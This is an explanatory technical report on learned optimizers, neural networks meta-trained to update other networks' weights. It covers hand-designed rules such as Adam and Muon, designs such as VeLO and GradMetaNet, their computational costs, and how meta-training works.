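# Learned optimizers: how neural networks are trained to update other neural networks, and why their algorithms are hard to read

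## Hand-written update rules and the idea of training one

A learned optimizer is a small neural network that trains other neural networks. It replaces the short, hand-written formula that ordinarily turns measurements from each step of training into changes to the weights of the network being trained. Researchers call the subject "learning to optimize" or "learned optimization". In AI safety, "learned optimization" can also mean a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, but this report uses the term for the training of update rules.

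### Loss, gradient and training step

A neural network computes an output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights on the connections between the network's units, and large language models have billions of parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some examples. For a network that classifies pictures, the loss is high when the correct label gets a low probability. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss.

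At each step, the training program draws a small batch of examples, computes the loss on it, and then computes the gradient, which holds one number for every parameter. That number is the rate at which the loss changes as the parameter increases and the others stay fixed. If a parameter's gradient is 4, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.004, and lowering it by 0.001 lowers the loss by about the same amount. Kingma and Ba noted in *Adam* (2014) that computing the whole gradient takes the same order of work as computing the loss.

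The gradient does not determine how far to move the parameters. It gives the slope only at their current values, and it varies from batch to batch even when the parameters do not change, because each batch is a random sample. The update rule is the function that computes the change in the parameters from the gradients and whatever the program has stored from earlier steps.

### Four rules written by hand

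Gradient descent moves every parameter against its gradient:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameter after step $t$, $g_t$ is its gradient, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, or step size, a small positive number that a person picks. When the gradient is computed on random batches of data, the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The lecture slides *Overview of mini-batch gradient descent*, by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, describe how gradient descent goes wrong. The loss often has the shape of a ravine, steep across and gently sloping along the floor. The gradient is then large across the ravine, where the parameters need to move only a short way, and small along the floor, where they need to move far. A large learning rate makes the parameters oscillate between the walls, while a small one makes them move slowly along the floor.

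Momentum is one remedy. The rule keeps a velocity $v$ for each parameter, and the gradient changes the velocity instead of the parameter:

$$v_t = \beta\, v_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + v_t$$

The constant $\beta$ is slightly below 1, so old gradients fade gradually. Successive gradients across the ravine have opposite signs and largely cancel. Gradients along the floor have the same sign, so the velocity builds up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times the plain gradient step, which is ten times for $\beta = 0.9$.

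RMSProp deals with a different trouble, that gradients in one layer of a network can be far larger than in another, so that no single learning rate suits both. It keeps a running average $s$ of each parameter's squared gradient and divides by the root of it:

$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{s_t}}$$

An older method, rprop, used only the sign of the gradient. Hinton and colleagues explain why that fails with small batches. If a parameter's gradient is +0.1 on nine batches and −0.9 on the tenth, the gradients sum to zero and the parameter should stay about where it is, but rprop moves it nine times one way and once the other. Dividing the gradient by a slowly changing average of its size keeps the divisor similar from one batch to the next, so the gradients can still cancel.

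Adam puts the two remedies together. It keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient, much like momentum, and a running average $s$ of its square, like RMSProp:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad s_t = \beta_2 s_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat s_t = \frac{s_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat s_t} + \epsilon}$$

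Kingma and Ba suggest $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, which guards against division by zero. The terms with hats are the bias-corrected averages. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small for the first steps, especially the average of the squares, which changes more slowly. Dividing by $1-\beta^t$ corrects this exactly if the gradients' statistics stay the same over time. Without the correction, a $\beta_2$ near 1 makes early steps very large, and training often diverges.

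Suppose a parameter receives the gradient 4 and then the gradient 0.04, and the step size is 0.1. Both gradients are positive, so every rule lowers the parameter, by these amounts:

| Rule | First step (gradient 4) | Second step (gradient 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Momentum (0.9) | 0.4 | 0.364 |
| RMSProp (0.9, average starting at zero) | 0.316 | 0.003 |
| Adam (0.9, 0.999) | 0.1 | 0.068 |

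Gradient descent's step shrinks a hundredfold along with the gradient. Momentum hardly slows down, because it keeps nine tenths of its old velocity, or 0.36, and the new gradient adds only 0.004. After the first gradient, Adam's bias-corrected averages of the gradient and its square are 4 and 16. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$, so the parameter moves by the step size, 0.1. After the second gradient, the averages are about 1.92 and 8.00, the quotient is about 0.68, and the parameter moves by 0.068. RMSProp's first step is about three times the step size because it has no bias correction.

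If both gradients were a thousand times larger, gradient descent would move 400 and then 4, while Adam's moves would stay the same. Kingma and Ba stress this property most. The scale of the gradient cancels out of the quotient, and a step seldom exceeds $\alpha$ by much, so a person can guess a sensible $\alpha$ in advance. However, a parameter whose gradient has been zero for a long time and then jumps can move by about $3.2\,\alpha$ at the default settings. When gradients keep changing sign, $\hat m$ shrinks relative to $\sqrt{\hat s}$ and Adam takes smaller steps, which is reasonable because the direction is uncertain.

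### Clipping, schedules and the baselines of 2026

In practice, people add other techniques to the update formula, such as gradient clipping, which limits the damage from a rare, huge gradient. In the common version, if the whole gradient vector is longer than a threshold, it is scaled down to that length. If the parameter in the example were the only one, a threshold of 1 would reduce its gradient from 4 to 1, and gradient descent would move the parameter by 0.1 instead of 0.4. Clipping also helps Adam, because a single huge gradient would otherwise stay in its long average of squared gradients and shrink that parameter's steps for hundreds of updates.

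A learning-rate schedule changes $\alpha$ during the run. Many runs start with a warm-up, in which the rate climbs from near zero, and end with a decay. Hinton and colleagues explain that lowering the rate removes jitter caused by differences between batches. They also warn that lowering it too early brings a quick improvement but then slower learning. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, clip at 1.0, warm up over the first 5% of steps and then decay the rate along a cosine curve, to a tenth of its peak for their language models. A pilot run for the Portuguese language models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) had 2,000 steps of warm-up, 9,000 at a constant rate and about 1,000 of decay. The right settings also depend on the update rule. In one set of runs in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), AdamW had 2,000 warm-up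 steps and Muon had none.

AdamW and Muon are the hand-designed optimizers that a new method has to beat in 2026. AdamW is Adam with decoupled weight decay, which means that each step also shrinks every weight by a small fraction, separately from the gradient and its averages. Muon orthogonalizes the momentum of a whole weight matrix. This keeps the momentum's directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so that a few dominant directions cannot take up most of the step.

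Muon is usually used together with a rule such as AdamW. The version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, accepts only the weight matrices of hidden layers and leaves biases and embeddings to the other rule. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of large language models, describes the same division, with Muon updating most of the network.

Whether Muon or AdamW is better depends on what one measures. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained multi-billion-parameter models on trillions of tokens and found Muon consistently ahead of AdamW. In the much smaller comparison by Akhtar and colleagues, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs on equal data. But their unoptimized version of Muon took more than half of the training time, and on equal time AdamW was ahead on both language models, by 3% to 7%. In *Pretraining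 Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that once the initial training data is large enough, models trained with AdamW perform better after fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular use. A claim that a learned optimizer "beats the baseline" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used, how much it was tuned, and whether the comparison held data or time equal.

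### One form for all of them

All of these rules fit one form, which Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, write as a pair of equations:

$$h' = F(h, g), \qquad \Delta\theta = w^{\top} h'$$

The optimizer state $h$ is everything the optimizer stores between steps. The function $F$ computes the new state $h'$ from the old state and the new gradient. The readout weights $w$ then turn the new state into the change in the parameter, $\Delta\theta$.

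For momentum, the state is a single number, the velocity, with $F(h,g) = \beta h - \alpha g$ and a readout weight of 1. Gradient descent has no memory, so its $F$ discards the old state and returns $g$, and the readout weight is $-\alpha$. Adam's division by $\sqrt{\hat s}$ has to happen inside $F$, because the readout can only multiply and add. Its state for one parameter holds $m$, $s$, the step count needed for bias correction, and the quotient. The readout weight is $-\alpha$ for the quotient and 0 for the rest. With a step count in the state, $F$ can also implement a schedule. Muon fits if $h$ and $g$ stand for whole matrices.

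A learned optimizer keeps this form but replaces $F$ with a neural network, often a small one that runs separately on every parameter. Adam's $F$ is a few lines of hand-written algebra, while the network's $F$ depends on perhaps thousands of weights, called meta-parameters and usually written $\phi$. Training finds these along with the readout weights.

### The inner and the outer loop

Two training processes are now in play, one inside the other. The inner loop is an ordinary training run: the optimizer, with $\phi$ held fixed, updates some other network, the optimizee, for a number of steps. The outer loop, or meta-training, changes $\phi$ so that inner loops turn out better. PyLO's *Background*, an introduction to an open-source library of learned optimizers, lists its steps:

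1. Draw a training task at random, such as a small image classifier.
2. Run the learned optimizer on it for a set number of steps.
3. Score the run, for instance by the loss at the end. This score is the meta-loss.
4. Adjust $\phi$ to lower the meta-loss, and go back to the first step, for thousands of tasks.

Trying several learning rates and keeping the best is a crude outer loop. To compare fairly against hand-designed baselines, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew 2,500 random settings for each problem and kept the best ones. Random search can work for the two or three constants of momentum or Adam, but it is impractical for the thousands of weights in a learned optimizer. The outer loop therefore needs the meta-gradient, an estimate of which direction to change each weight.

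One reason to train an update rule is to save computation on later problems. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) places learned update rules in a wider family of methods that do a lot of computation in training so that each similar problem afterward takes less. The other reason is that training can fit the rule to a particular class of problems. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, by which no algorithm for combinatorial problems does better than random search on average over all of them. An algorithm can then do better only by specializing in some class of problems, and examples may describe that class better than a person's analysis can. This argument is weaker than it may look, because nobody trains networks on all possible problems, and Adam is already specialized,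 in that its inventors and users kept it because it works on the networks people build. Whether a trained rule can do much better has to be settled by experiment.

### From synaptic rules to 2016

The idea of training an update rule is older than any of the rules above except gradient descent and momentum. In *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, from the early 1990s, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed treating the rule for changing a connection between neurons as a function with adjustable parameters. The function was the same in many neurons and used only locally available information, since they wanted a biologically plausible rule. They proposed finding its parameters with gradient descent or with genetic algorithms, which keep and vary the best of many candidates. They tried such rules on a model circuit for conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia* and on simple logical functions.

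In the history given by Andrychowicz and colleagues, Runarsson and Jonsson replaced the simple parametric rule with a neural network in 2000. A year later, two groups, Younger and colleagues and Hochreiter and colleagues, fed one network's gradients into a second network that did the learning, and trained the two together. Schmidhuber had already taken a more general approach in 1992 and 1993, with networks that modify their own weights, but this generality made the learning rules very hard to train.

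The 2016 work made the approach practical for networks with tens of thousands of parameters. Its optimizer was a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The same network updated every parameter of the optimizee, keeping a separate memory for each. The outer loop still used a hand-written rule, Adam, to train this network.

On random ten-dimensional quadratic functions and on a small digit classifier, the trained optimizer lowered the loss faster than SGD, RMSProp, Adam and Nesterov's version of momentum. The comparison was not very demanding, because the runs lasted only 100 steps and the other optimizers had tuned learning rates but default values for their other constants. The trained optimizer was also faster on a classifier with twice as many hidden units and on one with a second hidden layer. It no longer worked when each unit applied the kinked ReLU function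 to its input instead of the smooth sigmoid.

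## How a neural network is made into an update rule

Andrychowicz and colleagues gave every parameter its own copy of one small network, which takes in that parameter's gradient and returns its change. A single network that handled all the parameters at once would be impractical at any useful size. For an optimizee with 10,000 parameters, one layer connecting every gradient to every change would have 100 million weights, and it would fit only optimizees with exactly 10,000 parameters.

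A rule of this kind is coordinate-wise, like SGD, RMSProp and Adam. The number of meta-parameters does not depend on the number of copies, so a rule meta-trained on a classifier with a few thousand weights can run unchanged on a model with a billion, though it may not train that model well.

The drawback is that each copy receives information about only its own parameter. Suppose the loss is $25(x+y)^2 + 0.25(x-y)^2$, a ravine that lies diagonally between the parameters $x$ and $y$, with its minimum at zero. At $x = y = 0.04$, both gradients are 4, and $x$ should fall by 0.04. At $x = 4$, $y = -4$, the gradient of $x$ is again 4, but $x$ should fall by 4, a hundred times as far. The two cases can be distinguished only by the gradient of $y$, which is 4 in the first and −4 in the second. A coordinate-wise rule therefore has to make the same change to $x$ in both cases on its first step. The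 history of $x$'s gradient helps on later steps, but it is a poor substitute for using both gradients together. Much of the later work on these designs consists of giving the copies more information while keeping the shared network small.

### An LSTM for every parameter

The 2016 optimizer is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network in which each unit holds a stored value. Learned gates set how much of the old value the unit keeps, how much new input it adds, and how much it passes on. At every training step, each copy of the network takes its parameter's gradient and its own memory from the previous step, runs them through two layers of 20 units, and outputs one number, which the program adds to the parameter. Momentum and running averages are not built in, so if they are useful, meta-training has to find weights that make the gates compute something like them.

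The uneven gradient sizes that RMSProp corrects for also trouble the LSTM, because neural networks tend to ignore small variations in their inputs next to large ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore split each gradient $g$ into a size and a sign:

$$g \;\to\; \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{\log|g|}{p},\ \mathrm{sgn}(g)\right) & \text{if } |g| \ge e^{-p} \\[2ex] \left(-1,\ e^{p} g\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

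with $p = 10$. A gradient of 4 becomes the pair (0.14, 1), and a gradient of 0.04 becomes (−0.32, 1), so a hundredfold drop moves the first input by less than half a unit. The logarithm alone would run off to minus infinity as the gradient approaches zero. Below $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, the first input therefore stays at −1 and the second shrinks in proportion to the gradient: 0.00001 becomes (−1, 0.22). Multiplying all gradients by a suitable constant also worked, but the split was more robust and did slightly better on some problems.

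The main drawback of the LSTM is that it needs far more memory and computation than Adam, though this didn't matter much for the small optimizees of 2016. Each of its 40 units keeps two numbers between steps, its stored value and its output, which makes 80 numbers per parameter where Adam keeps two. At four bytes per number, the optimizer state for a model with a billion parameters would take 320 gigabytes instead of 8. The LSTM has about 5,100 weights, so each parameter needs some 5,000 multiplications per step, compared with perhaps a dozen operations for Adam.

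Sharing one set of weights was also too restrictive in one of the 2016 experiments, which trained an image classifier with both convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and fully connected layers. The researchers used two LSTMs instead of one, with a separate LSTM for each type of layer.

They also described ways for the copies to communicate. In the simplest, some units in each LSTM output their average across all the copies instead of their own value. If each copy can compute the square of its gradient, this average gives every copy the length of the whole gradient vector, which is enough for gradient clipping. A more elaborate version adds a memory matrix shared by all parameters. In theory it can reproduce BFGS, a classical method that estimates the loss's curvature from successive gradients and would handle the diagonal ravine well. But the full matrix has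 one entry for every pair of parameters, so large models would need a compressed form.

### Running averages and a tiny feedforward network

Six years later, Metz, Freeman and colleagues removed the recurrent memory in *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022). Their optimizer, small_fc_lopt, stores running averages much like those of hand-designed optimizers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feedforward network with no memory, turns these averages into a step. This remains a standard design, and Huang, Thérien and colleagues use it as one of their two base architectures in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026).

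Some of the averages come from Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer made to save memory. For a weight matrix, Adafactor stores an average squared gradient for each row and each column instead of for every entry. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix therefore needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. To estimate the value for a single entry, Adafactor multiplies its row's average by its column's average and divides by the mean over all rows. If these are 4, 1 and 2, the estimate is $4 \times 1 / 2 = 2$.

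The MLP has 39 inputs for each parameter, which Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *PyLO*, list as follows:

| Input | Number | How the program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | From the current batch |
| Parameter value | 1 | The weight itself |
| Momentum | 3 | Running averages of the gradient, at three decay rates |
| Squared gradient | 1 | Running average, as in Adam |
| Row and column averages | 6 | Adafactor's averages, at three decay rates |
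| Normalized momentum | 3 | Each momentum divided by the root of the squared-gradient average |
| Reciprocal roots | 7 | One over the root of the squared-gradient average and of the six row and column averages |
| Rescaled gradient | 3 | Gradient divided by the root of Adafactor's estimate |
| Rescaled momentum | 3 | Momentum divided by the root of Adafactor's estimate |
| Time | 11 | $\tanh(t/x)$ for step $t$ and $x$ = 1, 3, 10, and so on up to 100,000 |

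The time inputs rise from 0 to 1 at different speeds, each as the step count passes its value of $x$. At step 1,000, the input for $x = 10$ is already at 1, the input for $x = 1{,}000$ is at 0.76, and the input for $x = 100{,}000$ is at 0.01. These inputs let the MLP implement a learning-rate schedule.

One update takes the following steps, in the order that PyLO's introduction gives. The program first brings the running averages up to date with the new gradient and computes the features from them. It then normalizes every feature, except the time inputs, by dividing it by its root mean square across the tensor. A tensor is one block of parameters, such as a layer's weight matrix or its biases. Next, the MLP runs once for each parameter, through two hidden layers of 4 units, and outputs two numbers, a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. The program combines them into a change and subtracts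 it from the parameter:

$$\Delta\theta = \lambda_1\, d\, \exp(\lambda_2\, m)$$

Metz and colleagues set both constants to 0.001 to keep the first steps small. If the MLP outputs $d = 2$ and $m = 500$, the exponential is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and the change is $0.001 \times 2 \times 1.65 \approx 0.0033$. With $m = -500$, the change would be 0.0012. Only $d$ determines the sign of the step, while $m$ scales its size, so adding about 693 to $m$ doubles the step. The constants are as much a part of the trained rule as the weights are. Janson and colleagues give 0.01 for both constants in their implementation, where $d = 2$ and $m = 500$ would produce a change of about 3.

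The normalization makes the rule insensitive to the scale of the gradients, as Adam is. If every gradient in a tensor were a thousand times larger throughout training, the normalized inputs would be practically the same. The normalization also passes a little information between the copies, since each input now reflects how a parameter compares with the rest of its tensor.

The optimizer has 197 meta-parameters: 190 weights and biases in the MLP and 7 decay rates for the running averages. Adam is nearly a special case. One of the inputs is Adam's ratio of momentum to the square root of the average squared gradient, and an MLP that output this input unchanged would take Adam's step, up to a scale factor shared across each tensor. The designers built much of what is known about optimization into the inputs and used meta-training to learn how to combine them.

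Metz and colleagues tested how large the MLP has to be and which inputs it needs. They varied the width of the hidden layers from 2 to 256 units and found that even a very narrow network could beat their best hand-designed baseline, a variant of AdamW for which they had tried 1,000 settings. Wider networks did better and varied less between meta-training runs, but with diminishing returns. More inputs generally helped. Adafactor's averages alone did poorly, but together with a few momenta they did as well as the full squared-gradient averages, which take more memory. In all these comparisons, the learned optimizer was meta-trained and tested on the same task, so the results show how well a design can fit one problem but are weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

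The MLP design keeps four running averages per parameter in memory, plus the much smaller row and column averages, while Adam keeps two. How much it slows training depends on how much other work a training step contains. Metz and colleagues timed a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 43 million parameters on a single TPU, Google's chip for machine learning. With a large batch, a step took 91 milliseconds under SGD and 132 under the learned optimizer. With a small batch, it took 30 and 71. The learned optimizer added about 41 milliseconds in both cases because its work depends on the number of parameters, not the number of examples. This made the step 45% longer with the large batch and more than twice as long with the small one.

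The learned optimizer needed fewer steps than the tuned baseline on both main tasks, but the same effect determined which was faster in seconds. The learned optimizer was faster on a convolutional network, whose gradients take a lot of computation for its size, and the baseline was faster on a small fully connected network.

### VeLO: a network that writes the rule for each tensor

The 197-parameter optimizer applies the same small MLP to every layer of every model. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) found that such networks do well on single tasks but lack the capacity to do well on many. Enlarging the MLP adds a lot of computation, because it runs for every parameter. A network that runs once per tensor adds very little by comparison. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, it runs once, while the MLP runs a million times.

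The nn_adam optimizer, from the 2022 study of tradeoffs, keeps Adam's formula but uses an LSTM with 32 units to set Adam's learning rate, its two decay rates and its $\epsilon$ for each tensor at every step. Other designs fed the output of a tensor-level network into the per-parameter network as extra inputs. These inputs slow the per-parameter network down, and a network with only a few units can hardly use them.

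In VeLO, the tensor-level network writes the weights of the MLP instead. A network whose outputs are another network's weights is a hypernetwork. One step of VeLO goes like this:

1. For each tensor, the program computes summary features of its gradient averages, and adds features of the loss and of the progress of training.
2. A small network processes each tensor's features. The program takes the maximum of each result over all tensors and adds it to every tensor's own features, so that all of them share one pooled signal.
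3. An LSTM with 512 units runs once for each tensor, with separate memories. It outputs a step-size signal and a list of mixing coefficients.
4. The coefficients combine a bank of learned weight sets into a single MLP for this tensor at this step.
5. This MLP, with two hidden layers of 4 units, runs for every parameter in the tensor on about 30 features, nearly the same as in the table above but without the time inputs. It outputs a direction and a magnitude.
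6. The program turns these into a change, scaled by the LSTM's step-size signal and by the norm of the tensor's parameters, which is the length of the tensor taken as one long vector.

The mixing in the fourth step simplifies the LSTM's output, which only has to specify a blend of ready-made rules instead of every weight in the tiny MLP. The MLP can then compute different functions for a bias vector and an embedding matrix, or for early and late training, and it takes no more computation per parameter than a fixed MLP of the same size.

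VeLO also takes two kinds of input that have no counterpart in Adam's formula: the loss and the fraction of training completed. It keeps running averages of the loss over ten timescales, along with their lowest values so far, and compares them to produce features that are near −1 when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when it is diverging. The LSTM can use these features to respond when a run is going wrong. The fraction of training completed enters as $\tanh(10(t/T - s))$, where $t$ is the current step, $T$ is the planned number of steps and $s$ takes nine values from 0.03 to 1.1. Each of these features switches from −1 to 1 around the point where $t/T$ passes $s$. VeLO can use them to fit a schedule to the length of the run, but the user has to fix that length in advance. The training program also has to pass the loss to the optimizer at every step.

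Metz and colleagues compared VeLO's architecture with five others on a mixture of four small image tasks. The three designs with a tensor-level network reached a lower meta-loss than the two with only a per-parameter MLP, and the hypernetwork reached the lowest. This result supports the argument about capacity, but only on the tasks used for meta-training.

### Running costs

Metz and colleagues fitted VeLO's update time to a formula with a fixed overhead plus a time per parameter. On a TPU, VeLO's time per parameter was about 46 times that of SGD. Enlarging the LSTM increased only the fixed overhead, which is negligible when the network being trained has more than roughly a million parameters.

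A 46-fold increase over SGD's update can add little to a training step, because SGD's update takes a tiny share of the step. Metz and colleagues estimated how much time VeLO would add for PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters spread over thousands of chips. Each chip holds about 176 million parameters, which VeLO would update in about 0.3 seconds. A full training step of PaLM takes 17.6 seconds, so VeLO would add about 2%. This assumes that no two chips update the same parameters. In the programs they used, chips often repeated each other's work, and the overhead ranged from almost nothing to twice the training time.

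In the most recent measurements, Janson and colleagues, whose PyLO library runs learned optimizers on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs), found that the bottleneck is moving data, not arithmetic. A straightforward program writes all 39 features of every parameter to the GPU's main memory and reads them back. Their custom code never stores the features. It computes them twice, once to collect the averages for normalization and once to feed the MLP. This cut the MLP optimizer's update time by 86% to 88% on two test models. At about 900 million parameters, the straightforward version ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU, while the custom version still worked.

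The table gives their times on one A100 GPU, in milliseconds per step. Their MLP has 32 units in each hidden layer, not 4.

| Model | Computing the gradient | Adam-type update | MLP update | VeLO update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformer, 87 million parameters | 56 | 5 | 100 | 113 |
| Language model, 356 million | 590 | 20 | 319 | 284 |
| Language model, 913 million | 1,339 | 48 | 682 | 443 |

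For the largest model, a complete step takes 46% longer with the MLP than with AdamW, and 28% longer with VeLO. To match AdamW's training time, the MLP would have to reach the same loss in about two thirds of the steps. These measurements used a single GPU, which has room for only small batches, and the overhead shrinks as the batch grows. It also shrinks when several GPUs divide the update between them instead of each computing all of it. With a language model of 125 million parameters on four newer H100 GPUs, dividing the update reduced the overhead relative to Adam to 9% for the MLP and 13% for VeLO, compared with about 2% for Muon.

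So with specialized code, these designs are no longer too slow for large training runs. The memory they need for additional running averages is harder to avoid.

### Letting parameters interact

VeLO's pooled signal and the row and column averages pass summaries between parameters, but they do not let the rule compare two particular weights, as the diagonal ravine requires. One remedy is to process the MLP's output as a whole matrix. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) orthogonalizes this matrix, as Muon does with momentum, and then normalizes it. Another remedy is to build a learned network that reads many gradients together. Such a network should respect the symmetries of the optimizee.

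Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. An update rule should therefore swap the corresponding updates and leave the others unchanged. This property is called equivariance. Coordinate-wise rules have it automatically because they don't take a parameter's position as input. An ordinary network that reads a whole weight matrix lacks it, and would have to learn the same rule separately for every possible ordering of the neurons.

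*Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) gives a general algorithm for constructing equivariant layers. The algorithm takes a description of which dimensions of which tensors can be reordered together, and constructs the most expressive linear layers that are equivariant to those reorderings. It works for convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. Used as learned optimizers, the resulting networks improved on earlier designs in small experiments, but nobody had yet shown that one such network could train optimizees of any architecture, as a coordinate-wise rule can without modification.

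Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues (2025) point out in *GradMetaNet* that learned optimizers usually receive the gradient averaged over a batch, which omits useful information. If a parameter's gradient is 3 on one example and −3 on another, the average is zero, just as it would be if both gradients were zero. The mean of the squares is 9 in the first case and 0 in the second. Such means of squares are closely related to the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predictions change when a parameter moves and serves as an estimate of curvature. Adam cannot recover the mean of the squares because it squares the gradient after averaging. Gelberg and colleagues prove that no method can compute certain curvature-based updates from the average gradient alone.

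GradMetaNet therefore takes in the gradients of the individual examples. Storing them in full would be impossible for large models, but for one example the gradient of a weight matrix has a simple form:

$$\nabla_{W_l} = g^{(l)} \left(a^{(l-1)}\right)^{\top}$$

Here $a^{(l-1)}$ holds the outputs of the previous layer's neurons and $g^{(l)}$ holds the gradients with respect to the inputs of this layer's neurons. Each entry of the matrix is the product of one number from each vector. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two vectors hold 2,000 numbers, while the matrix holds a million. Storing the vectors for a batch of 128 examples takes 256,000 numbers, still fewer than the million in the batch's averaged gradient. Ordinary training already computes both vectors. In a transformer, the gradient for each token, or piece of text, has the same form.

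GradMetaNet first tags each neuron of the network being trained with its layer. Neurons in the input and output layers also get individual tags, because those neurons are not interchangeable. Several of GradMetaNet's own layers then combine information across neurons and across examples, in a way that does not depend on the order of either. GradMetaNet then sums over the examples, combines information across neurons again, and computes one number for each weight from the features of the two neurons that the weight connects. A learned optimizer feeds these numbers, along with its other inputs, to a per-parameter MLP or a universal neural functional, and adds the output to an ordinary momentum step as a correction.

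Gelberg and colleagues first tried this on a two-parameter regression whose loss has a diagonal ravine, where the optimizers with GradMetaNet took a more direct path. On larger tasks, they compared how many steps each optimizer needed to reach the best test loss of Adam with a tuned learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Adam took 2.3 times as many steps as a learned optimizer with the MLP alone, and 4.6 times as many as one with GradMetaNet added. The gain was smaller on a transformer language model. The MLP alone was slower than Adam, adding GradMetaNet made it 1.09 times as fast as Adam, and the best combination, which used a universal neural functional, was 1.82 times as fast. These comparisons are in steps rather than seconds, so the time spent running the larger network may offset part of the gain. GradMetaNet so far works only for fully connected networks and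 transformers, and Gelberg and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

With fixed constants, Adam computes each parameter's update from the step count and two running averages of that parameter's gradient. The table shows what each design can express beyond that, whether or not meta-training finds a rule that uses it.

| Design | What it reads or stores that Adam does not | What it can express that Adam cannot |
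|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise LSTM | 80 learned memory values per parameter | Momentum whose decay rate changes with the recent gradients |
| Per-parameter MLP | Gradient averages over several timescales, row and column averages, the parameter's value | Steps that depend on whether short and long averages agree; a built-in schedule |
| VeLO | The loss, the fraction of training completed, a signal pooled over all tensors | A different rule for each tensor and stage of training; smaller steps when the loss rises |
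| Universal neural functional | The gradients of many weights together | Changes to one weight that depend on the gradients of others |
| GradMetaNet | The gradients of individual examples | Steps adjusted to curvature that the averaged gradient does not reveal |

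## How meta-training adjusts the network

An architecture fixes which update rules a learned optimizer can express, and meta-training selects one of them. It searches for meta-parameters $\phi$ that make training runs turn out well on average:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(\phi, \tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task drawn from the task distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $L$ is the meta-loss of a training run on that task, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws.

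### One outer step

Suppose the optimizee has a single parameter $x$, its loss is $x^2/2$, and it starts at $x = 1$. The optimizer is gradient descent, and its learning rate is the only meta-parameter, so $\phi$ is one number. The gradient of $x^2/2$ is $x$, so each inner step multiplies $x$ by $1-\phi$. From $\phi = 0.1$, an outer step goes like this:

1. Draw a task. There is only one here, but normally the program picks a dataset and a network at random and gives the network random weights.
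2. Run the inner loop for 100 steps. The parameter goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and so on.
3. Compute the meta-loss. The average loss over the 100 steps is 0.0213.
4. Compute the meta-gradient. It is −0.25, so a higher $\phi$ would lower the average loss.
5. Move $\phi$ against the meta-gradient. With an outer learning rate of 0.1, $\phi$ rises to 0.125, and the next run has an average loss of 0.0163.

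In a real learned optimizer, $\phi$ holds hundreds or thousands of weights, and each outer step averages over several tasks. A hand-designed optimizer usually updates $\phi$ in the fifth step. Huang and colleagues use AdamW and take 100,000 outer steps.

When meta-training averages over tasks, a task with large losses can dominate the average. For VeLO, Metz and colleagues rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length 1 before averaging. This worked well in practice, but it means the outer loop no longer minimizes any well-defined meta-loss.

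### Average loss or final loss

The meta-loss is usually either the average training loss over the run or the loss at its end. The average includes the loss at every step, so it rewards fast early progress, while the final loss depends only on the end result. In the example, the final loss at $\phi = 0.1$ is already about $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$, and its meta-gradient is about $-8 \times 10^{-8}$. The final loss therefore gives almost no reason to change $\phi$, even though $\phi = 1$ would reach the minimum in one step.

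With noisy gradients, meta-training on the final loss and on the average loss over a run can favor opposite behavior. A high learning rate keeps the loss up for most of a run but can lead to a lower final loss if the rate decays late. Metz and colleagues meta-trained VeLO on the final loss and found that it reached lower losses than an optimizer trained on the average could. But under such an optimizer, the loss may stay flat for a while, and in extreme cases it rises during part of the run, which makes it hard to judge a run before it finishes.

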